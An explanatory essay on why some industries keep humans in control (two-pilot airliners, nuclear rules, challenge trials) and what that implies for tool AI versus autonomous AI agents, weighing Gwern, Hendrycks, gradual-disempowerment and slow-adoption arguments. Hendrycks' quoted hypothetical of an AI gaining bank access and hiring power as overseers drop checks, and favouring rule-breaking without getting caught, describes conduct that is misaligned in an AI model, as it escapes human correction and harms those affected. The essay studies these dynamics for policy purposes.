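# When industries keep less autonomous technology for safety's sake, and what this means for tool AI

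## What counts as keeping a less autonomous system

Many industries, usually citing safety, keep a person at the controls of a machine even after engineers have built, or say they could build, a version that needs no operator. People who work on AI policy are interested in these cases because of a proposal to build AI as a tool that advises people, instead of AI that acts on its own. If other industries have turned down profitable autonomy for safety's sake, the AI industry might do the same, but the precedent is much weaker if they only seem to have done so.

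US airliners must still have at least two pilots, while some taxis now run without a driver. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the two-pilot minimum for airline flights, and the wording was the same in the copy that CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal rules, checked in February 2026. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a driverless car from October 14. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. Why have airliners kept both pilots when these taxis no longer have drivers?

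It isn't obvious that keeping pilots in airliners counts as restraint. An industry that keeps humans because nothing else works yet hasn't passed up a more autonomous system. If airlines are holding back, it may be because mistakes in the air kill more people, or because pilots have a stronger regulator and a stronger union behind them.

### Autonomy as a scale

Autonomy here means how much a system decides and does without a person approving or supervising each step. Engineers have been ranking degrees of autonomy for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI systems by risk, traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlled undersea machines.

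The most widely used scale for road vehicles has six levels and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International. The table pairs SAE's names for the levels with the plainer descriptions in *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
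|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or steps in for a moment in an emergency | Drives and monitors |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and monitors |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives and monitors |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, and asks for help when it cannot continue | Stays ready to take over |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives, within a limited area | Rides |
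| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives everywhere | Rides |

SAE reserves "driver assistance" for Level 1, but NHTSA also writes of "Level 2 advanced driver assistance systems". Level 2 is the relevant meaning when people compare cars that have driver assistance with driverless cars, which are Level 4 and above.

SAE defines each level of driving automation by the role the designers expect a person to play, whatever the person actually does. If a driver stops watching the road while cruise control is on, the car's level does not rise. The level also depends on which feature is in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip.

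Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 on this scale makes a taxi driver's job easier but saves the company no wages. Level 3 saves none either, because somebody still has to sit there ready to take over. The company saves the driver's whole wage only at Level 4. Much the same is true of airlines, where decades of better autopilots save no wages until a flight needs one fewer pilot. An industry can therefore automate a great deal and still keep a person in the job, so the cases worth studying are those where the next step would have removed that person or the need for their approval.

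### Tool AI and AI agents

Tool AI informs or assists people and takes little or no consequential action without them. The standard example is a route planner, which ranks routes for a driver, who then picks one and drives it.

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world, with little human approval along the way. One example is a coding agent that takes a bug report, edits the files, runs the tests and installs the fix.

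Not everyone uses the words this way. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent" among researchers. Among the leading companies, OpenAI defines agents by the result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and its own use of software. By either definition, a system that occasionally stops to ask permission could still count as an agent.

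The route planner example comes from Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who seems to have introduced the idea of tool AI in 2011. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his account at length. In it, a tool and an agent both start by working out which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. The tool then shows the user the calculation, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can build either one if they can separate the two steps, which Karnofsky thought was possible in most or all modern software.

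Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a similar point about current systems. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers mean it to operate without the user's involvement, and they treat that as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. Their five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In one example, they keep the model, the software and the request (help understanding the economic effects of generative AI) the same and vary only the role. An operator plans and runs the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on demand. A consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent, which comes back to ask about preferences. An approver hears from the agent only when it reaches a step that someone has marked as risky, and an observer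 can only watch.

A developer can sell the same model as both a tool and an agent, which an aircraft maker cannot easily do with a cockpit. This makes restraint easy to adopt and easy to undo. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, tries to address this in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, published in 2025. To count as "passive" under his definition, an AI must have very little ability to act or to carry out complex tasks without direct human control, "even under modest modification". A chatbot that a customer can turn into an agent with an afternoon's programming would presumably not qualify.

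A tool can also have large effects without acting. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that navigation apps only display routes, but so many drivers follow those routes that the apps change the traffic. A weakness of any scale based on expected roles, including SAE's, is that a person who approves whatever appears on the screen still counts as the decision-maker.

### A test for genuine restraint

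Restraint means keeping a less autonomous system although a more autonomous one is available and would save its user money. A case has to meet five conditions to count:

1. The more autonomous option worked.
2. It was cheaper once all costs were counted.
3. Rivals could adopt it.
4. The older system stayed in use for years.
5. Safety was a real reason for keeping it.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from the research group AI Impacts, set out to collect similar cases, in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but passed it up because it would have harmed others. The five conditions are looser about motive. A railway that keeps its drivers because it would have to pay for crashes is acting from self-interest, so AI Impacts would leave it out, but it has still kept the human for safety's sake. Self-interest is probably also the more useful motive to understand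 for anyone hoping to influence companies.

The cost condition is harder to meet than it looks. Taking the driver out of a taxi saves a wage but adds the cost of sensors, computers, mapping, remote support staff and a great deal of engineering. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $2.05 billion. The division holds other businesses too, and Waymo is paying for rapid expansion (it runs in 15 US cities and lists 15 more as next), so the loss doesn't show whether a driverless ride costs more or less than an ordinary one. According to Hubbard, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, though taxis with drivers also spend time empty. A cab company that still employs drivers in 2026 may do so because they are cheaper, so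 keeping them is not evidence of restraint.

Rivals matter because an operator without any can be slow to automate without losing business. A state monopoly that keeps its staff for thirty years is therefore weak evidence of what would happen under competition. The condition about years is meant to exclude ordinary delay. Fleets last a long time, and an owner who waits for old machines to wear out before replacing them has made no decision about safety.

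Whether safety was a real reason is the hardest condition to check, since companies, unions and regulators can all invoke safety while wanting something else. A useful check is to ask whether the human would stay if everybody agreed that the machine was just as safe. It also helps to look at what the decision-maker asks for before allowing a change. In aviation that is an equivalent level of safety, the requirement that a new way of operating be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Manufacturers have suggested to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, that one pilot could fly long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. A separate part of EASA's research looked at flights with a single pilot throughout. AIN_PLACEHOLDER

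AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that EASA had concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with today's cockpit design. This finding supports the claim that safety is a real reason for the second pilot, which is one condition for counting the case, but it casts doubt on another condition, that the more autonomous option works.

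Cases can turn out in three ways. Restraint held if all five conditions were met and the human is still there. It gave way if the human stayed for a time and then left while the other conditions still applied. It was never tested if the alternative was immature or no cheaper, so the industry's record is evidence for neither side. Each verdict applies only as of a given date, because an untested case becomes a tested one when the technology improves. A strict rule may also keep the technology immature, since few companies will pay to perfect a machine they cannot sell.

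### The firm's choice as an inequality

A little algebra helps to separate the pressures on a firm. Take one vehicle, or one crew position, over one year:

- S is the cost gap: what the firm saves by removing the human, after paying for the extra technology.
- ΔH is the added expected harm, in dollars, from running without the human.
- λ is the harm share, the fraction of that harm that the firm has to pay for.
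- K is the yearly cost of getting and keeping approval.
- R is the revenue lost because customers, insurers or staff object.

The firm keeps the human when

S < λΔH + K + R.

Suppose S is $200,000, ΔH is $1 million, and K and R are both zero. At λ = 0.1 the firm expects to pay $100,000 for the added harm, which is less than it saves, so it removes the human. At λ = 0.3 it expects to pay $300,000, so it keeps the human. The decision changes at λ = 0.2, which is S divided by ΔH. Counting everyone's losses, removing the human causes a net loss of $800,000 at any λ, since it saves $200,000 and does $1 million of damage. The firm with λ = 0.1 still gains $100,000, because other people bear $900,000 of the harm.

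Approval costs can keep the human in place when liability doesn't. With λ still at 0.1, a K of $150,000 brings the right-hand side to $250,000 and the human stays. But approval costs are often fixed, so a large operator can spread them over more vehicles. If testing and paperwork cost $3 million a year, K is $300,000 per vehicle for a fleet of ten and $3,000 for a fleet of a thousand. To hold back a big company for long, a gatekeeper, meaning a body whose approval a system needs before anyone may use it, has to be willing to refuse approval, because expense alone won't be enough.

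The law can also change λ. Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not anyone was careless, raises it. A safe harbor frees a firm from a heavier duty if it meets some condition. Aguirre's scheme combines the two, with strict liability for AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous, and ordinary fault-based liability for other AI, including passive AI. The firm then pays a different share of the harm for each system, so the single term λΔH no longer applies. Instead, the firm compares its bill for harm without the human (λ₁H₁) with its bill with the human in place (λ₀H₀). Suppose each system does $1 million of expected harm, with λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₀ = 0.2. Removing the human now adds $300,000 to the firm's bill, more than the $200,000 it saves, so the firm keeps the human even though the two systems are equally safe.

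A ban adds an expected penalty to the right-hand side, equal to the chance of getting caught in a given year multiplied by the cost of getting caught. In the example with λ = 0.1, a 5% chance of a $1 million fine adds only $50,000, so the firm still gains by breaking the rule. A $5 million fine at the same odds adds $250,000, which is enough to deter the firm. An airline that would lose its license to fly would lose its whole business, so even a small chance of detection is enough to deter it.

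All of this assumes that ΔH is positive. If it is negative, the autonomous system is safer, and liability gives the firm a reason to remove the human. With ΔH at minus $500,000 and λ at 0.3, removing the human saves the firm $150,000 in liability on top of the $200,000 in costs, so the firm keeps the human only if K and R total more than $350,000. Firms and regulators cannot observe ΔH directly, so they act on estimates. A regulator that cannot yet establish equivalent safety may keep the human whether ΔH is positive or negative.

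## The view that competition removes the human wherever autonomy pays

Some writers on AI expect the cost gap between humans and machines to eventually outweigh every reason for keeping the human. Machines get cheaper and better every year and human workers mostly do not, so a firm that keeps the human for safety's sake gives up more money each year. They expect the firm eventually to replace the human or lose its customers to a firm that already has. Few of these writers welcome this, and several think it could end in catastrophe.

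The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the best-known version of the case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky's proposal. Gwern argues that agents beat tools because they earn more money and become more intelligent.

### The cost of waiting for approval

The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law in computer engineering. Under this law, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time.

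Suppose a person spends six minutes of an hour-long job checking the machine's work. Dropping the check saves 10% of the time, and few firms would take a serious risk for that. But if the machine becomes a hundred times faster, its 54 minutes shrink to about half a minute while the check still takes six, so a firm that drops the check finishes the job twelve times as fast. In general, if the person takes a fraction h of the original time, a faster machine cannot make the whole job more than 1/h times as fast. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where an overseer who accounts for half the delay limits the firm to doubling its speed, "a crippling disadvantage".

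The check would still be worth keeping if it caught enough mistakes, but Gwern doubts that it will for long. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the program and picked among its suggestions. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of the human partner's errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Overseers also lose their skills, as drivers do when they follow GPS directions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that "oversight degrades the overseer", but they want designers to build agents around the overseer's needs.

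Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) turn the same idea into an economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The cost of automating a task keeps falling with the price of computing, but the cost of verifying the result hardly falls because it depends on human time. This would explain why the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds. On longer tasks, firms cannot afford to check everything, and using unchecked work becomes "privately rational". Catalini and colleagues call the human-in-the-loop arrangement "dynamically unstable", partly because firms that automate junior jobs stop training the people who would later do the checking. They don't think the outcome is inevitable, since companies could compete on verified results and the law could make companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

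Customer demand also favors autonomy, because people want results more than advice. As Gwern writes of map apps, "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are building agents because "it makes business sense".

Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". This is a weaker claim than that competition always removes the human.

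### Whether agents also become more intelligent

The second half of the argument begins with a proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless. This follows because an agent can always decline to act, and it is then a tool.

Acting helps because a system learns faster when it can choose what to learn from. For example, a program might have to find the point on a line where the right answer switches from "no" to "yes". It needs roughly 1/ε random examples to get its error rate down to ε, or about 1,000 for 0.1%. If it can pick each example, it needs only about ten, because each one can halve the stretch of line where the switch could be.

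Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of an AI system. A network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to work on a hard question. It can also choose its training data, its own design and the experiments it runs in the outside world. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional standard by learning to predict human moves, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a user would watch next. It switched to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, so that recommendations took account of what people watched later. The lead researcher said the change was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

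But much of this activity never leaves the computer. A chatbot that decides what to focus on and how long to think before showing its user an answer is still tool AI. AlphaGo could play itself endlessly without affecting anyone. A developer can train a system as an agent and sell it as a tool, so the argument is strongest where learning requires action in the world, as with laboratory experiments or a robot arm practicing its grip. However, the training may shape how the product behaves. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anybody wants an agent.

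The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a different reply in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), which compares intelligence to physical strength. A weak person driving a forklift can outlift a champion, and the strength belongs to the person and the forklift together. In AI, the forklift is the large language model, which learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. A little extra training then turns it into a chatbot or an agent. Barak put the forklift's share of the computing at 99.9%, since no system could learn on that scale by acting and waiting for rewards. Tools and agents would then specialize instead of competing, and most of the capability could be in models that do not act.

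The evidence since then is mixed. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a model gains up to about three bits of information from each token it learns to predict, but at most one bit from a pass-or-fail task, which may take a million tokens to attempt. The article suggests that prediction gives models their breadth and reinforcement learning gives them depth in narrow areas, which is close to Barak's division of labor. But it also describes a large shift toward reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* credits 18 months of OpenAI's progress to reinforcement learning and other training on top of a single base model, GPT-4o. Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) reports that Scale AI, which helps several large developers train their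 models, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. The 99.9% figure, which measures a share of computing rather than of capability, looks out of date.

Barak's reply also does not rebut the economic half of the argument. Barak expects people to build agents and does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. Turning a tool into an agent takes little effort, and competition gives firms a reason to do it.

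### Selection among firms and machines

Gwern mostly considers why one user or firm would prefer an agent. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) considers what happens when many firms face that choice repeatedly. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents seem to meet all three, because companies adapt them for different uses, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever sells.

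In a story Hendrycks labels hypothetical, a company gradually gives an AI more autonomy. Human overseers check its work carefully at first, but after months without a correction, the company drops the checks "in the name of efficiency". After the AI has spent a year writing good advertisements from detailed instructions, the company just asks it for a new campaign. This broader goal may require money and staff, so the AI gets access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to give AIs this autonomy lose out to those that do. Selection also favors AIs with looser rules, since one told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it.

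Every step in the story follows from a good record, but a good record is poor evidence about rare disasters. After 1,000 checks without an error, the true error rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if one error did $10 million of damage, the expected harm would be $30,000 per decision. A manager who is paying a reviewer's salary may still drop the reviewer after 1,000 clean checks, especially if other people would bear most of the damage.

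Selection favors whatever the environment rewards, and the environment of an AI product includes courts and regulators, so the comparison with evolution does not settle which traits will win. If no regulator will certify an airliner for one pilot, the two-pilot design is fitter. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could block the process, but thinks it would have to be on an unprecedented scale.

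### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI would weaken regulators, who could otherwise hold out against firms indefinitely. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labor, which gives workers money to spend, and states need their citizens' taxes and military service. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar wherever AI does most of the work.

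Here too the individual decisions are reasonable. A firm reduces human oversight to keep up with its rivals, and a government automates its offices to save money. Employers stop training people for work that machines may soon do, so fewer people can do it and the machines become harder to refuse.

Lobbying is the part of this argument most relevant to restraint. The inequality treats the cost of approval as fixed, but companies can spend money to change the rules. If a rule prevents an operator of 10,000 vehicles from saving $200,000 a year on each, it costs the operator $2 billion a year, so even a very expensive campaign to repeal it could be worthwhile. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more value a limit gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that keep limits may fall behind countries that don't.

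*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. The scenarios also offer few real cases. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry's decades of influence over policy and public opinion. This example shows that companies can shape rules in their favor, but not how often safety rules are relaxed once they become expensive.

### Why firms may adopt too soon

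Firms can move too fast even without rivals. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they keep doing damage. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely.

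In simplified form, a sector should switch when

G > p × a × η × L.

Here G is the extra output from switching now, p is the current probability that a disaster is coming, a is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector gets stuck, and L is the total later loss if it does. Because p falls over time, it is best to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors that could do the least damage. A firm makes the same calculation but counts only its own share of the damage in L, so it switches earlier.

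In their main example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors that have switched to the new technology are then stuck with it. Output grows at 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one. On the best path, the new technology reaches every sector after about 40 years. For a sector where the yearly damage would be three times its output, the formula gives a wait of about 35 years. A firm in that sector that pays for half the damage switches after about 24 years, and one that pays for a third switches after about 18.

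Even 18 years is a longer wait than the competition view would predict. The model represents each sector with a single firm, so no rival can take its customers. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, the best path takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth can slow private firms down too, as long as they pay for enough of that damage.

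Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, starting in the sectors where they would lose least themselves, which can be where the harm to others is greatest. AI-made disinformation, for instance, might be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax on the new technology delays adoption but leaves the order unchanged. Separate taxes for each sector could correct the order, but the government would need to know the likely damage in every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is to let low-damage sectors choose freely and bar high-damage ones from using the technology until a set date. They prove that when firms bear less than the full damage, some version of this policy is better than no intervention.

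The case for delay depends on people learning about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if regulators learn from real use instead, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals harms sooner. This is a good objection to delaying adoption in every sector, but a weaker one to restricting the most dangerous sectors first, since regulators could learn from the safer ones, at least where the lessons carry over.

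### What the view predicts

Rivals add a term to the inequality. Let D be the yearly profit that a firm loses because its competitors have removed the human and cut their prices. The firm now keeps the human only if

S + D < λΔH + K + R.

Suppose S is $200,000 per vehicle and the right-hand side is $300,000. While every firm keeps the human, D is zero and no firm has reason to change. Once rivals' lower fares cost a firm $150,000 per vehicle, the left-hand side reaches $350,000 and the firm removes the human too, which raises D for the firms that still keep one. If the view is right, restraint should fade as the cost gap grows and collapse quickly after the first few firms give it up. A rule that binds every firm keeps D at zero, but the firms' incentive to get rid of the rule still grows with S.

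The view includes no deadline, so an industry that still keeps a human in the role after ten years does not refute it. Stronger evidence against it would be an industry where the savings from removing the human had grown large over decades and the rule requiring one had not weakened.

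## The view that dangerous industries routinely hold automation back

Writers who study aviation, medicine and nuclear power often find that industries where mistakes kill people are slow to adopt new technology, even when it looks profitable. If they are right, AI developers who kept people in control would be following a fairly common practice.

### Aviation's slow race to the top

In a race to the bottom, one company cuts its spending on safety and its rivals do the same to match its prices. In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 report for a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt looked for such a race in aviation. He interviewed people who work in the industry and examined how much automation it used, according to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020). Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety, and some evidence of a slow race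 to the top, in which standards rise.

Aviation companies were using AI to predict when parts would need maintenance, plan routes and advise staff, but not to control flights, even though airlines compete hard on thin margins and so had reasons to cut corners. Makers of military aircraft electronics were even more cautious. These findings were preliminary, and people who have spent their careers in an industry proud of its safety record may describe it too favorably.

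Part of the caution comes from certification, which takes so long that a company may wait years for any return on a new system. There was also no established way to judge how an AI system would perform in varied conditions, and companies were reluctant to sell one until standards existed. This caution is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because a company waiting for a test to exist has not rejected a system that works.

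Airlines also share a reputation, because an accident on one makes passengers nervous about all of them. The industry therefore discourages competition over safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus retracted the ad.

A shared reputation is mainly a reason for an industry to accept a strict regulator. It does less to make each firm careful on its own. Suppose a crash would cost ten airlines of equal size $10 billion in lost bookings, spread evenly. The airline that crashed would lose only $1 billion, so it would have too little reason to prevent the crash. But all ten would gain from a rule that made them all more careful.

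Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing paid large fines, lost orders and suffered lasting damage to its reputation. In the inequality, R rose along with λΔH, and their sum can exceed the harm itself. A firm that expects such losses may be more careful than the law alone would make it.

But the MAX also fits poorly with the idea of a race to the top. Boeing developed it in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, and the US regulator certified it. The prospect of huge losses did not prevent the mistake, though the losses that followed may have made manufacturers more careful.

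Aviation also tries to find problems before they kill anyone. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes a system in which anyone working in aviation can report a hazard anonymously and without punishment, and analysts search the reports for early signs of accidents. A passenger's risk of dying on a US airline is now below 1 in 98 million. To show from experience alone that it was as safe, at the usual 95% confidence level, a new system would need at least 294 million passenger trips without a death. Regulators therefore have to rely on tests and engineering arguments.

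Five years after Hunt's report, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed aviation safety and AI experts and described a similar position. Regulators allowed AI only in work unrelated to safety and banned machine learning during flight. They had broad plans to allow more of it, so the ban may be temporary.

### Why adoption is slow where mistakes are costly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the spread of those products, which they expect to take decades. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

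One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting the illness from the treatment.

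The need for safety also slows learning. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, mastered its games in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but developers needed two decades because they could make each road trial only somewhat larger than the last.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think companies are naturally cautious. They say races to the bottom were extremely common in industries such as meatpacking, mining and early aviation, because customers and workers could not easily judge safety and firms did not pay for the harm they caused. The races ended once regulation made firms pay. They also see a link between safety and success in driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise lost its license and Uber sold its self-driving unit. That is a small sample, and they left open how Tesla's more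 aggressive approach would turn out.

Narayanan and Kapoor share Gwern's doubts about requiring a person to approve every action. They expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the system to lose out to a less safe rival. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, which let a system act alone most of the time. An industry could therefore follow their advice, automate slowly and carefully, and still end up with hardly anyone approving individual decisions.

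*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that attackers can do harm without going through the slow process by which organizations adopt technology. The argument from slow adoption therefore applies to airlines and hospitals but not to criminals.

### Teams of people and machines

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, offers a simpler reason for keeping people involved: they make the machines more useful. MIT News' *Robots and us* describes his argument, from his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*. Engineers spent decades expecting fully automatic submersibles to take over deep-sea exploration. But as underwater communications improved, vehicles turned out to work better with even a little contact with people.

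Apollo's planners first thought of the astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts ended up handling many critical tasks, including the landings. The onboard computer gave them finer control instead of replacing them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*, Mindell says that Soviet spacecraft were more automated mainly because their computers were less advanced. Airliners can land themselves in some conditions, but their pilots constantly make small corrections and catch other people's mistakes. Mindell recommends aiming for "the perfect 5" on Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation.

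If Mindell is right about these cases, nobody gave up a better machine, so they are not examples of restraint. They suggest that S, the saving from removing the human, is often smaller than engineers expect. Mindell counts 30 to 40 examples and says that human judgment tempered autonomy in every one. But he also used them to predict that driverless cars would be used only in niches such as college campuses and military bases. Waymo's 1.5 million California rides in a month show that this prediction was wrong.

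Driverless taxis still have people supporting them remotely, which a defender of this view could cite in reply. Hathaway, reviewing Mindell's book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, quotes him as saying that automation "transforms but does not eliminate" human involvement. That may well be true of every machine, but if one remote worker can look after many cars, the taxi company still saves most of its drivers' wages.

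### Technologies that people gave up

The AI Impacts project on resisted temptations looks for cases where people gave up more. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher on the project, studied three such cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a rough range for the cost of each.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups |
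| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Protesters, voters, politicians and regulators |
| Human challenge trials for covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total | Research ethics committees |

Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a form of geoengineering, would cost only about $1–10 billion a year. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) attributes the lack of progress on it largely to scientists' early influence. A taboo kept research to one or two papers a year until the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen broke it in 2006, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Researchers tried to run two outdoor experiments between 2010 and March 2023, but neither went ahead. Governments will not try geoengineering without evidence from such experiments, so campaigners who stop a small trial also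 delay full-scale use.

AI Impacts' other *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) study compares nuclear power across countries. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy closed all its plants after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to phase out its own after Fukushima. The United States kept its reactors but repeatedly tightened the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun there in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

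AI Impacts estimates that under different rules, US nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. Moving a fifth of the country's generation (about 800 million megawatt-hours a year) from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. Compared with natural gas, the financial saving would be close to zero. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the collapse of earlier hopes for nuclear power to construction delays and cost overruns as well as safety concerns. The extent to which nuclear power is an example of restraint depends on how much of its expense came from safety rules.

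In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that such trials would have brought covid vaccines one to eight months sooner and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. If each person who died lost ten years of life, that would be 72,000 to 576,000 lives, roughly in line with the figure from AI Impacts.

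### Norms, blame and missed practice

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* identifies social norms as the main cause its cases share, especially when they back up enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its standing in medicine and possibly its survival, as well as a fine. Norms vary by country, as they do for nuclear power, but scientists can spread them across borders.

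Another cause is that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something good. Suppose that removing a human operator would save 100 lives and cause 10 other deaths. A regulator who counted all lives equally would approve. But if regulators get only a twentieth as much credit for a life saved as blame for a death, the 100 lives saved count as 5 against the 10 deaths, and the regulator refuses. A regulator can therefore keep a human operator in place after the machine has become safer, so the operator's presence does not prove that the machine is more dangerous.

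Limits on using a technology can also stop it from getting cheaper. The cost of early nuclear plants fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled, until construction slowed. If each doubling cuts the cost by 10%, an industry that stops after three doublings is left with costs at 73% of the starting level, about twice the 35% it would have reached after ten.

This is a problem for the competition view, which assumes the cost gap keeps growing while firms hold back. But a limit in one industry does not stop other industries from improving the same sensors and software. AI Impacts is very uncertain whether limits on the use of AI would do much to slow the development of dangerous systems.

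### Who was tempted, and by what

AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is whether anyone could have captured the value. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but a large country that paid for it would gain only about $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth as much. Releasing a covid vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives but might not have earned its maker much more money. By contrast, an airline that removes a pilot saves the pilot's salary. The cases show that norms can hold back a technology whose benefits are spread across many people, which is easier than holding back one that pays its user directly.

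None of the three cases is about autonomy, either. Each concerns whether to use a technology at all, while an industry that keeps a human operator already uses most of the technology. It is also easier in these cases to see whether anyone is using the technology. Neighbors notice a nuclear power plant going up, but a company can let its software do a little more without approval each month, and outsiders may never know. A rule against autonomy would have to define how much human involvement is enough, and somebody would have to check that the involvement was real.

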